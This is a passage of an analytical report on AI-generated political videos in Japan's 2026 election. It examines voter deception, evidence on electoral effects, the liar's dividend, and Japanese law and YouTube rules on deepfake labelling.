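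None of the five claims was a fabricated AI video, and the only one that mentioned AI was that a real video was AI-generated. Ogasawara's survey is good evidence that election falsehoods often convince the people who come across them, but it can't be used to estimate how many viewers believed the fake street interviews, let alone a video of two leaders dancing.

Still, the condominium story was believable because it offered a simple explanation for something people could see happening, and the results suggest that AI videos that do the same are likely to deceive people. For example, an AI video of an invented passer-by making the same complaint would probably convince many of the people who believed the story.

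### Can people recognise an AI video?

Furuta thinks viewers can no longer tell real videos from AI-made ones by eye. Older deepfakes had blurred faces or odd mouth movements, but many newer ones have realistic lighting, blinking rhythms and small changes in the voice. He describes giving up on telling them apart while watching supposed footage of air strikes on Iran on social media. If a professional fact-checker can't tell, most viewers probably can't either.

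GMO Brand Security and NABLAS also concluded that outsiders could not accurately identify AI fakes with current technology. But these expert judgements are about the best fakes, and many AI videos are as clumsy as the Philippine video of opposition leaders.

Viewers can recognize a video of Noda and Saito dancing as fake without finding a visual flaw, because the scene is so unlikely. They wouldn't have that clue in a realistic clip of either man making a dull statement about tax.

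For the report *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026), University of Tokyo researchers ran an experiment on how 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India reacted to videos. Participants rated the videos' accuracy on a seven-point scale, and the researchers also measured how unsure participants were. Some warnings were prominent messages and others were discreet AI labels. The discreet labels did little to make people more cautious.

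Asking viewers whether a video is accurate does not test whether they know AI made it. They may recognise an AI reconstruction and still think it describes a real event correctly, or they may think the footage is genuine but the speaker is lying. The experiment is therefore more useful for judging warnings than for measuring how often people recognise AI video.

A proper test of whether viewers can recognize AI videos has to include real videos too. Suppose someone watches 50 AI clips and 50 real ones, and correctly identifies 40 of the AI clips but also calls 20 of the real ones fake. They are right about 80% of the AI clips but only 60% of the real ones, or 70% overall. Someone who called every clip fake would catch all the AI clips without being able to tell them from real ones. Campaigns that urge voters to be more suspicious could push people toward calling real videos fake.

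### Did the videos change votes?

Jun Azumi, who lost, said that altered clips had hurt his campaign. The clips may well have reduced his vote, but his defeat doesn't show that they did, because almost everyone in his position lost.

The Centrist Reform Alliance fell from 167 seats to 49 and won only seven single-seat districts. Its members who came from the Constitutional Democratic Party, as Azumi did, dropped from 144 to 21, or by about 85%. A candidate from that group would have been at serious risk of losing even without any clip.

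There were many other reasons for the defeat. Masamitsu Takahashi, a senior commentator at Jiji Press, describes the election as a vote of confidence in Takaichi, whose cabinet had approval ratings of around 70%. The LDP had also said it might cut the consumption tax on food to zero for two years, which took away an issue that had hurt it in July 2025. The Alliance accepted the country's security laws and, with conditions, restarting nuclear reactors, which probably drove away liberal voters. Its share of the proportional vote was nearly 14 percentage points lower than the combined share of its two founding parties in 2024.

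To show that a clip made the difference, researchers would need a comparison, such as between Azumi's result and those of similar candidates nobody had targeted, or between the same voters' views of him before and after the clip spread. Even a large drop in his support would be ambiguous if other candidates from his party lost just as much at the same time.

National polls give a rough idea of what happened during the campaign. Masao Matsumoto, a professor emeritus at Saitama University who runs a polling company, reports three surveys in which 260,000 to 270,000 people said how they intended to vote.

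| Survey dates | LDP, single-seat districts (%) | Alliance, single-seat districts (%) | LDP, party lists (%) | Alliance, party lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 January | 23 | 12 | 23 | 12 |
| 31 January–1 February | 25 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 3–5 February | 31 | 14 | 26 | 13 |

The video of the Alliance's leaders dancing reportedly spread between the first and last of these surveys. The party's support rose by a point or two over that period, though the LDP gained more. Matsumoto also found that the Alliance's support in each age group was almost the same as the Constitutional Democrats' had been in July 2025, so its weakness among younger voters seems to predate the February fakes.

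This is still weak evidence that the videos had no effect. Without them, the Alliance might have gained three points instead of two, and a national poll is a poor measure of support in a single district such as Azumi's. But blaming AI videos for the party's defeat doesn't explain why its support was already so low when the campaign began.

The campaign against Takaichi presents the same problem in reverse. Furuta argues that foreign influence operations can't have been strong enough to decide the election, since the LDP won by a landslide. That is a reasonable argument about who won, but it doesn't rule out a small effect, because the LDP might have won by even more without them.

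Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. Yamaguchi's slides describe one from a 2022 book, in which participants saw two real examples of false political information. A fair number then lowered their support for the politician or party involved, especially those whose support had been weak. Yamaguchi argues that this matters because there are many weak supporters, and changing the minds of 5% to 10% of people can transform a country's politics.

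The experiment makes an effect on votes plausible, but it measured support rather than votes, and people may forget what they saw by the time they vote. It also predates current video tools. In a real campaign, voters see attacks on several parties, along with news reports, replies and their friends' opinions, and some of these influences may cancel each other out.

In Yamaguchi's 2024 survey, false claims also seemed to strengthen existing opinions more than they reversed them. Among people who believed a claim, those who already disliked its target were more likely to become more critical than those who liked the target were to change their minds. If AI videos work the same way, they may do more to get existing opponents to vote than to convert supporters.

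The fakes increased, but a smaller share of voters said they had used social media or video sites to choose a party. In the exit poll reported by Adnkronos, the share was 42.7% in February, down 4.2 points from July 2025. People are not always aware of what has influenced them, so the figure may be too low. But neither this poll nor the experiment shows that AI videos changed the result in February.

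### When people take real footage for fake

A candidate in the February election posted a video of the large crowd at a campaign rally. The chatbot Grok labeled it AI-generated, but The Decoder reported that the footage was real.

It may have been the video in Ogasawara's survey, which also showed the crowd at a candidate's speech, but The Decoder does not name the candidate or the party. In that survey, 11.8% of voters had come across the false claim that the Alliance's crowd was AI-generated, and two-thirds of those believed it, or about 8% of all respondents. A further 4% or so believed that the photo of Takaichi's crowd came from New Year's Eve in Shibuya, so some voters believed false claims about each side's crowd.

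Researchers call one consequence of such confusion the liar's dividend, the benefit a dishonest person gets from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. Trump tried to do this in 2024 when he claimed that genuine photos of a rally for his opponent, Kamala Harris, had been altered with AI. Such claims become easier to make as more people learn about convincing fakes.

The Grok case is slightly different because nobody had to lie. The chatbot was wrong, and people who repeated its answer may have believed it. But the mistake gave the candidate's opponents what looked like independent evidence, which is more persuasive than their own word. A politician caught on video taking a bribe would find it just as useful if a chatbot wrongly called the video fake.

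Such mistakes can be common even if a detector is usually right. Suppose a tool is 95% accurate for both real and AI videos, and that 20 out of every 1,000 election videos are AI-made. The tool would correctly flag 19 of those 20 but also wrongly flag 49 of the 980 real videos, so 72% of the flagged videos would be real. These numbers are assumptions, and Grok, a general chatbot, may be much less accurate at this task.

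A candidate can have trouble proving that a video is real once a platform has removed its metadata. The candidate can release the original file or point to other people's footage of the same crowd, but may not persuade everyone who saw the accusation that the video was fake. A few days of doubt can hurt the candidate in a campaign of less than two weeks.

Distrust of this kind was already common online before the election. The University of Tokyo team analysed 3.36 million posts on X from October and November 2025 containing words related to disinformation. Discrediting the source was a particularly common tactic, and attacks on parties and the media were the most frequent topics. The researchers worry that people who learn to reject a source will reject it even when it is right.

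### What voters fear

In a Yomiuri Shimbun poll published in October 2025, 91% of respondents said they were concerned that false information on social media could influence election results, and 7% were not. The question covered all kinds of false information, including misleadingly edited clips of candidates' speeches, according to Asia News Network's *Over 90% of Japanese concerned about misinformation, disinformation on social media* (2025). The poll therefore does not measure how many people are concerned about AI videos in particular.

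The newspaper had found similar concern that spring. *88% Respond That Strengthening Fact-Checking Is Necessary*, in Asia Business Daily, reports that 84% of 2,012 people said they worried about false information affecting how people vote. The figure may have been higher in October because social media played a large part in the July election, or because the question was different.

Neither poll measured whether viewers were deceived. People who spot every fake may still be very worried about other voters, and nobody has reason to worry about a fake they believe. When the Yomiuri published the 91% figure, Japanese fact-checkers had found only one suspected AI fake that they considered worth an article in the most recent national election.

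## What must creators disclose, and what can they be punished for?

Japan has no general law against deepfakes of politicians, but posting them can break older criminal laws. Parliament added two rules in July 2026, one on AI labels and one on false claims about candidates. They take effect on 1 March 2027 and carry no penalties. YouTube already requires creators to disclose realistic AI videos of real people, so its rule probably affects more creators than the new rules will.

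### Offences that already apply

False or malicious posts about a candidate can fall under three offences, according to the July 2025 Jiji report in The Nation Thailand.

| Offence | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| False statement (Public Offices Election Act) | Publishing something false about a candidate, or distorting the facts, with the aim of preventing their election | 4 years in prison or a fine of 1 million yen |
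| Defamation (Penal Code) | Damaging someone's reputation by publicly alleging facts, whether true or false | 3 years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen |
| Insult (Penal Code) | Publicly insulting someone, even without alleging any facts | 1 year in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen |

The first row is based on *誰もが偽・誤情報にだまされる？！*, a leaflet from Ibaraki Prefecture's election commission, and the second on Kelly Warner Law's *Japan Defamation Laws*. Parliament raised the penalty for insult in 2022. The maximum had been 30 days' detention or a fine of 10,000 yen, according to Monolith Law Office. The Ibaraki leaflet still lists the old penalty.

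To prove the election offence, prosecutors must show that the poster wanted the candidate to lose. A committed opponent who posts a misleading fake plainly has that aim, but someone who posts one for advertising revenue can say they didn't care who won. The man behind the Kishida bulletin could have used a similar defence, since he called it a joke and no national election was under way.

The election offence protects candidates but not parties, according to a 2013 cross-party guideline on online campaigning from the internal affairs ministry (総務省). A fake that gives a party a communist-style logo might therefore not be an election offence, unless it also made a false claim about the party's leaders as candidates. Parties can still complain of defamation or insult.

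Fakes that flatter a candidate don't fit this offence either. Another paragraph of the same article forbids some false claims made to help a candidate win, including claims about who supports the candidate. Prosecutors could try to use it against fake street interviews, though it is unclear whether a court would count an invented passer-by as a supporter.

Sharing someone else's fake can be risky too. In its leaflet *「選挙妨害」や「虚偽事項の公表」は犯罪です*, Kobe's city government tells voters that the offence covers social media posts and urges them to check whether information is true before spreading it. Someone who cuts the joke out of a parody and reposts the rest may be at greater legal risk than the parody's maker.

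None of the three offences has a written exception for parody. A video of two party leaders dancing would probably still be safe from the first two, because it gives viewers no false fact to believe. The Kishida bulletin, especially the short version on X, would be harder to defend against a defamation complaint because it looked like real news.

Truth is a defence to criminal defamation when the facts concern the public interest and the speaker acted solely for the public's benefit. For claims about candidates, proof of truth is enough. But a creator who invents a politician's words can't prove that the politician said them, so the creator would have to argue that nobody would take the video as a factual claim.

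The offence of insult threatens obvious jokes most, because it doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. An AI label would show that a scene is invented, but the scene can still be humiliating. Courts have to balance the offence against freedom of expression, and politicians are expected to put up with more ridicule than private citizens. Prosecutors can't bring a defamation or insult case without a complaint from the victim, and a politician who complains about a joke may only give it more publicity.

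Japan appears to have had no reported prosecution over an AI video of a politician, and no reported court order to remove one. South Korea has a specific offence for election deepfakes. In December 2026 the Ulsan District Court convicted a would-be candidate and fined them 2 million won for a deepfake video that appeared to show them on the cover of *Time*, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo's *“타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결* (2026). It was the first case reported to the authorities under a provision that increases the penalty for false election claims made with deepfakes. Japan's offence of trying to stop a candidate from winning would not have covered that video, because its maker was promoting themselves.

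Creators could also commit two less obvious offences. The first is using a false name or identity to influence an election. This offence has covered the internet since 2013, so a creator who posed as a candidate could be guilty of it. The second is vote-buying, which in Japan includes paying people to campaign. Under the 2013 guideline, paying a contractor who independently plans a candidate's online campaign material is likely to count. A creator who is paid to devise campaign videos could therefore be in more legal trouble than an unpaid creator who makes crude jokes.

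### Civil claims and removal requests

A politician can also sue for damages or ask a court to order a video's removal. In a civil defamation case, the politician must show that the video lowered their standing in society. The creator is not liable if they show that the subject was of public concern, that they acted for the public benefit, and that the claim was true or they had good reason to believe it. The lawyer Ryoji Mori (森亮二, 2013) sets out this test in *ネット選挙運動の解禁とプロバイダ責任制限法の実務*, slides for internet companies. Mori adds that even facts about a candidate's private life often count as matters of public concern, and that a creator who wants to attack someone can still be acting for the public benefit.

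These defences help journalists who get something wrong after careful reporting, but they are much less useful to someone who knowingly invented a speech. That person would again have to argue that viewers understood the speech as a joke.

A person can have a claim over the use of their likeness even if it didn't damage their reputation. The internal affairs ministry's *特定電気通信による情報の流通によって発生する権利侵害等への対処に関する法律第26条に関するガイドライン* (2025) lists likeness as a separate right alongside reputation, privacy and a person's sense of honour. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2005 that using someone's likeness is unlawful when it goes beyond what a person should have to tolerate in society. Judges weigh factors such as the person's position, what they were doing, and the purpose and manner of the use.

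That case involved courtroom drawings as well as a photograph. The court accepted drawings of a defendant gesturing and holding papers, but not one that showed the defendant in handcuffs. It recognised that viewers take a drawing to reflect the artist's impressions and skill. Parody makers could argue the same about a cartoonish AI video, but that argument weakens as the picture becomes more lifelike, and a sexual fake would be particularly hard to justify.

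Famous people also have a right to control commercial use of their image. In 2012, the Supreme Court limited that right to uses intended solely to exploit a person's power to attract customers, such as printing their face on merchandise. A creator might earn money because viewers want to see Trump, but a video with a joke or a message also has some other purpose. It is uncertain how Japanese courts would apply this test to AI videos of politicians.

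Damages may come too late for a candidate, so a request to the platform is often more useful. Since 2013, Japan has had a special procedure for campaign material, or material meant to stop a candidate from winning, that damages a candidate's honour. The platform can ask the person who posted it whether they agree to its removal. If they don't object within two days, the platform can take it down without having to pay them damages. The normal waiting period is seven days, more than half of the 12-day campaign in February 2026.

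The platform doesn't have to wait if the post lacks the contact details that the law requires on such material. A username through which people can reach the account is enough, so a creator can stay anonymous.

To use the procedure, the candidate must identify the harmful content and explain how it damages their honour. Showing that a video is false isn't enough, and damage to honour would be difficult to show for a harmless dance. If the creator objects in time, the platform could face a claim from the creator for removing a lawful video or from the candidate for leaving up an unlawful one, according to *「公職の候補者等に係る特例」に関する対応手引き* (2025), a handbook from the industry council on the platform law.

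### How the July 2026 rules came about

False posts during the November 2024 Hyogo governor's election led the ruling and opposition parties to start discussing tougher rules. The LDP proposed clearer duties for platforms in February 2025, but the parties shelved the talks that summer over concerns about freedom of expression and political activity, and had not agreed on any rules by the July upper house election.

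The allegations about mass-produced AI videos in the LDP leadership contest later that year added pressure. Shimotsuke Shimbun's article on those videos, *【自民党総裁選動画問題】技術発展、量産容易に* (2026), quotes the phrases "zero practical experience", which sounds like a checkable factual claim, and "crowd-pulling panda", which is closer to an insult.

The new election rules would not have covered those videos. The Public Offices Election Act governs elections to parliament and to local assemblies and offices, but not a party's vote for its own leader, even when the winner becomes prime minister. A rival could still have complained of defamation or insult. The leadership contest helped prompt the new rules, which would cover similar videos in a parliamentary election.

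Parties agreed on the AI label in May 2026. According to Jiji Press' *Ruling, Opposition Parties Submit Bills on Social Media Use* (2026), six of them submitted the bills on 24 June: the LDP, the Japan Innovation Party, the Centrist Reform Alliance, the Democratic Party for the People, Sanseito and Team Mirai. The bills were not just an attempt by older parties to restrain newer ones, since Sanseito, which helped submit them, had done especially well among voters who used social media.

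A lower house committee unanimously approved the bills the next day, Jiji Press' *Lower House Panel OKs Bills on Social Media Use* (2026) reported. The upper house passed them into law on 13 July. The first big test should be the unified local elections expected in April 2027, when many prefectures and cities vote together, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026).

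### Who must label what

The Act requires the person who distributes the material online to label it. This will usually be the creator, but the wording could also cover someone who downloads a video and reposts it. Someone who makes a video but never distributes it has no duty to label it.

A label is necessary only if three conditions hold. First, someone used AI to create an image or video, or to alter one in more than a minor way. Second, viewers might mistake the result for something a camera recorded. Third, the material is for an election campaign or for an effort to stop a candidate from winning. For efforts to stop a candidate, the labeling duty runs from the official start of the campaign through polling day. The Act sets no separate dates for campaign material, because campaigning before the official start is already illegal.

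Parody doesn't need a label if nobody is likely to mistake it for real footage. The internal affairs ministry's summary of the Act gives illustrations and animation as examples. When the parties agreed on the rule, they also excluded material that viewers can clearly identify as AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections* (2026). A photorealistic video with a subtle joke might still need a label, because parody as such is not exempt.

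The 2013 guideline defines campaigning as activity to win votes for particular candidates in a particular election, and treats general commentary as neither campaigning nor an effort to defeat anyone. If the ministry keeps that interpretation for the campaign condition, a creator could post a realistic AI video about a politician during an election without a label, provided it was only commentary. Whether a video only mocks a candidate or tries to defeat them will often be debatable.

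The next table shows how the rule would apply to videos posted during a Japanese election after the rule takes effect. The answers are interpretations, since no court has considered the provision.

| Video | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake speech posted to win votes for a candidate | Yes | It is campaign material that viewers could mistake for footage |
| Fake street interviews backing a candidate | Yes, if posted to win votes | The rule also covers invented people |
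| Cartoon attacking a candidate | No | Viewers would not mistake it for footage |
| Two party leaders dancing | Probably not | The scene may be obviously fake, and may be only commentary |
| Cloned voice over an unaltered photograph | Probably not | The rule covers AI images and video, but doesn't mention sound |

The first example is close to a real case. J-CAST ニュース reported in an article on the proposed rules that an AI fake of a speech by Takaichi was circulating on 28 January 2026, the day after the campaign began. The gap for sound also matters, because the candidate who complained in July 2025 objected to an imitated voice in a YouTube video. If the pictures in that video were real, the new rule might not have required a label.

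The label must appear correctly on the viewer's screen, but the Act doesn't specify its size, wording or position. The labelling rule uses almost the same language as the older rule on contact details, under which a username that the platform displays automatically is enough. A platform's own AI notice might therefore be enough too. That would suit comedians who don't want a large notice over the joke, but many viewers might miss the platform's notice.

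### Rules without penalties

Under the second new rule, people who use the internet in connection with an election must not harm its fairness by publishing false or distorted claims about candidates. The rule resembles the old false-statement offence but applies even to people who aren't trying to stop a candidate from being elected. It could therefore cover someone who spreads a damaging fake to make money, or someone who spreads a false claim that flatters a candidate.

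Neither new rule carries a penalty. The Act changed the penalty provisions only by removing some, including those for breaking the old restrictions on campaign email. People can still go to prison under older law for lying to defeat a candidate. The lack of penalties matters more for labels, because leaving one out is not in itself an offence under older law.

The internal affairs minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, called the rules "extremely important" for keeping elections fair, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Officials said they had tried to balance fair elections against free speech. The national association of prefectural governors set up a study group in October 2025 and later asked the government to regulate social media in elections, according to Nagano Prefecture's *公職選挙法の一部を改正する法律等の成立を受けて* (2026). The statement thanked the government for a law that reflected the governors' requests and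 warned that fake videos had been misleading voters.

Critics doubt that rules without penalties will change much. J-CAST ニュース introduced an interview by describing the approach as basically "no penalties, left to the companies". The interviewee, Kazunori Kawamura, a Takushoku University professor and member of a ministry study group, argued that election commissions, the police and platforms need a system for working together. People outside a district can now interfere in its election through social media, and a local election commission can do little about that alone.

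The business newspaper Nikkei suggested that Japan may have avoided penalties to prevent friction with the United States, which has objected to the European Union's fines on technology companies. This would help explain why platforms aren't fined for weak measures, but not why individual creators aren't fined for omitting labels. Concern about free speech is a more likely reason for the lack of fines on creators.

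During the committee debate, Tetsuya Shiokawa, a Communist member of the lower house, called instead for greater freedom for voters, according to *選挙ＳＮＳ規制法案可決* (2026) in the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The Communists still supported the bills in both houses' committees. Shimbun Akahata reported the upper house vote in July.

Platforms may partly enforce the labelling rule. The Act requires large platforms to reduce the harm from several kinds of election information, including information that breaks the law. An AI campaign video without a required label would fall into that category, so a platform could remove it or show it to fewer people even though its maker faces no fine. Each company chooses its own measures, so some sites might act on a missing label while others do nothing.

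The critics are probably right that the rule won't deter someone determined to deceive. But its lack of penalties is useful because the boundary between commentary and campaigning is vague, and creators who risked a fine might label every joke or stop making jokes during elections. The rule is more likely to help by giving honest creators a clear practice to follow.

### YouTube's rules

YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI content since March 2024, whether or not an election is under way. A creator must tick a box when uploading a video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. The rule does not cover clearly unrealistic content such as animation and fantasy, minor changes such as colour correction, or the use of AI to help write a script.

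YouTube normally puts the disclosure notice in the video's description. For sensitive subjects such as elections, it may put a more prominent one on the video. It can also add a notice when the creator has not. If creators repeatedly fail to disclose, YouTube may remove their videos or stop paying them.

A creator who posts an AI video of a politician is therefore more likely to need a label under YouTube's rule than under the new Japanese one. YouTube's rule applies whether or not the video supports a candidate, and it covers politicians from any country. But both rules depend on how realistic the content seems, which makes them hard to apply to videos that put lifelike faces in absurd situations, such as the one of Noda and Saito dancing. Ticking the box is the safer choice in such cases, since it has little downside for the creator.

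In March 2026 YouTube opened its likeness-detection tool to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. It had already offered the tool to creators in its payment programme. Participants prove their identity with an official document and a short video of their face. YouTube then scans uploads for possible matches, much as its copyright system looks for copied songs. Participants can review the matches and request removal.

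Before removing a matched video, YouTube considers whether it is realistic, whether it carries an AI disclosure, whether the person is identifiable, and whether it has value as parody, satire or a matter of public interest. A public figure shown committing a crime or endorsing a candidate has a stronger case for removal than one shown dancing. The decision is still at YouTube's discretion, and a politician might use the tool to report unflattering jokes as well as deceptive fakes.

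The tool matches faces, so it would be of little use to a candidate whose voice someone had cloned over unrelated pictures. It also would not find invented people, such as grandmothers and passers-by, because they have no real face to match. It is not publicly known whether any Japanese politicians are in the pilot group.

### Do labels work?

A label can help only if viewers see it. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms to test whether they would be labeled. Under a third received a correct label.

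The audit tested whether platforms detected AI content, so it is weaker evidence about creators who disclose it themselves. They can still add a label when the platform's system fails. But the result is a problem for anyone who relies on platforms to catch creators who don't disclose. It also means that a missing label is poor evidence that a video is real, though viewers who get used to labels may assume it is.

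In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments on what happens when the warning does reach viewers. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were first told explicitly that the video was fake. When asked about the person's guilt, most participants still relied on the confession. Even people who believed the warning did so.

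Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the framing of the task could explain some of the effect, which is an important weakness. Participants heard a confession and then had to judge the speaker's guilt, so they may have thought the researchers wanted them to use the video. They also knew nothing else about the person, whereas voters usually have other information about a politician.

Still, the experiments are especially relevant to the Kishida bulletin, whose caption had the prime minister admitting "I definitely did it". An AI label might have stopped many viewers from thinking the broadcast was real, but it might not have changed the impression they got of him. A song or dance video contains no comparable accusation, so viewers have less to keep believing.

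In the University of Tokyo experiment, discreet labels did little to make viewers more cautious. The Japanese law would allow them because it doesn't set a minimum size. Large notices can spoil jokes, so a sensible compromise would be a small label for harmless parody and a prominent one for realistic videos in which a candidate appears to confess, insult voters or announce a policy.

### What the rules mean for the Trump and Putin video

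Japanese election law does not require Hiroto Aoyama to label a video of Trump and Putin singing about peace. The false-statement offence doesn't apply because neither man is a candidate in Japan. A defamation case would be unlikely to succeed because the video makes no obvious damaging claim about either of them. The Penal Code allows a foreign country's representative to make a complaint on behalf of its president, but it is hard to imagine either government doing so over a song about peace.

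The relevant rule is YouTube's. If the two men look lifelike, the video makes real people appear to do something they did not do, and Aoyama should disclose that when he uploads it. He doesn't have to if they look like cartoons. He could argue that the scene is clearly unrealistic because its subject is so unlikely, but a creator whose figures look lifelike would be unwise to rely on that argument.

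The new law will not affect this video in March 2027, even if he reposts it during a Japanese election. But a new version in which a realistic Trump urged Japanese voters to support a particular candidate would be campaign material. Anyone who posted it would have to label it as AI, unless viewers could easily tell that it wasn't camera footage.
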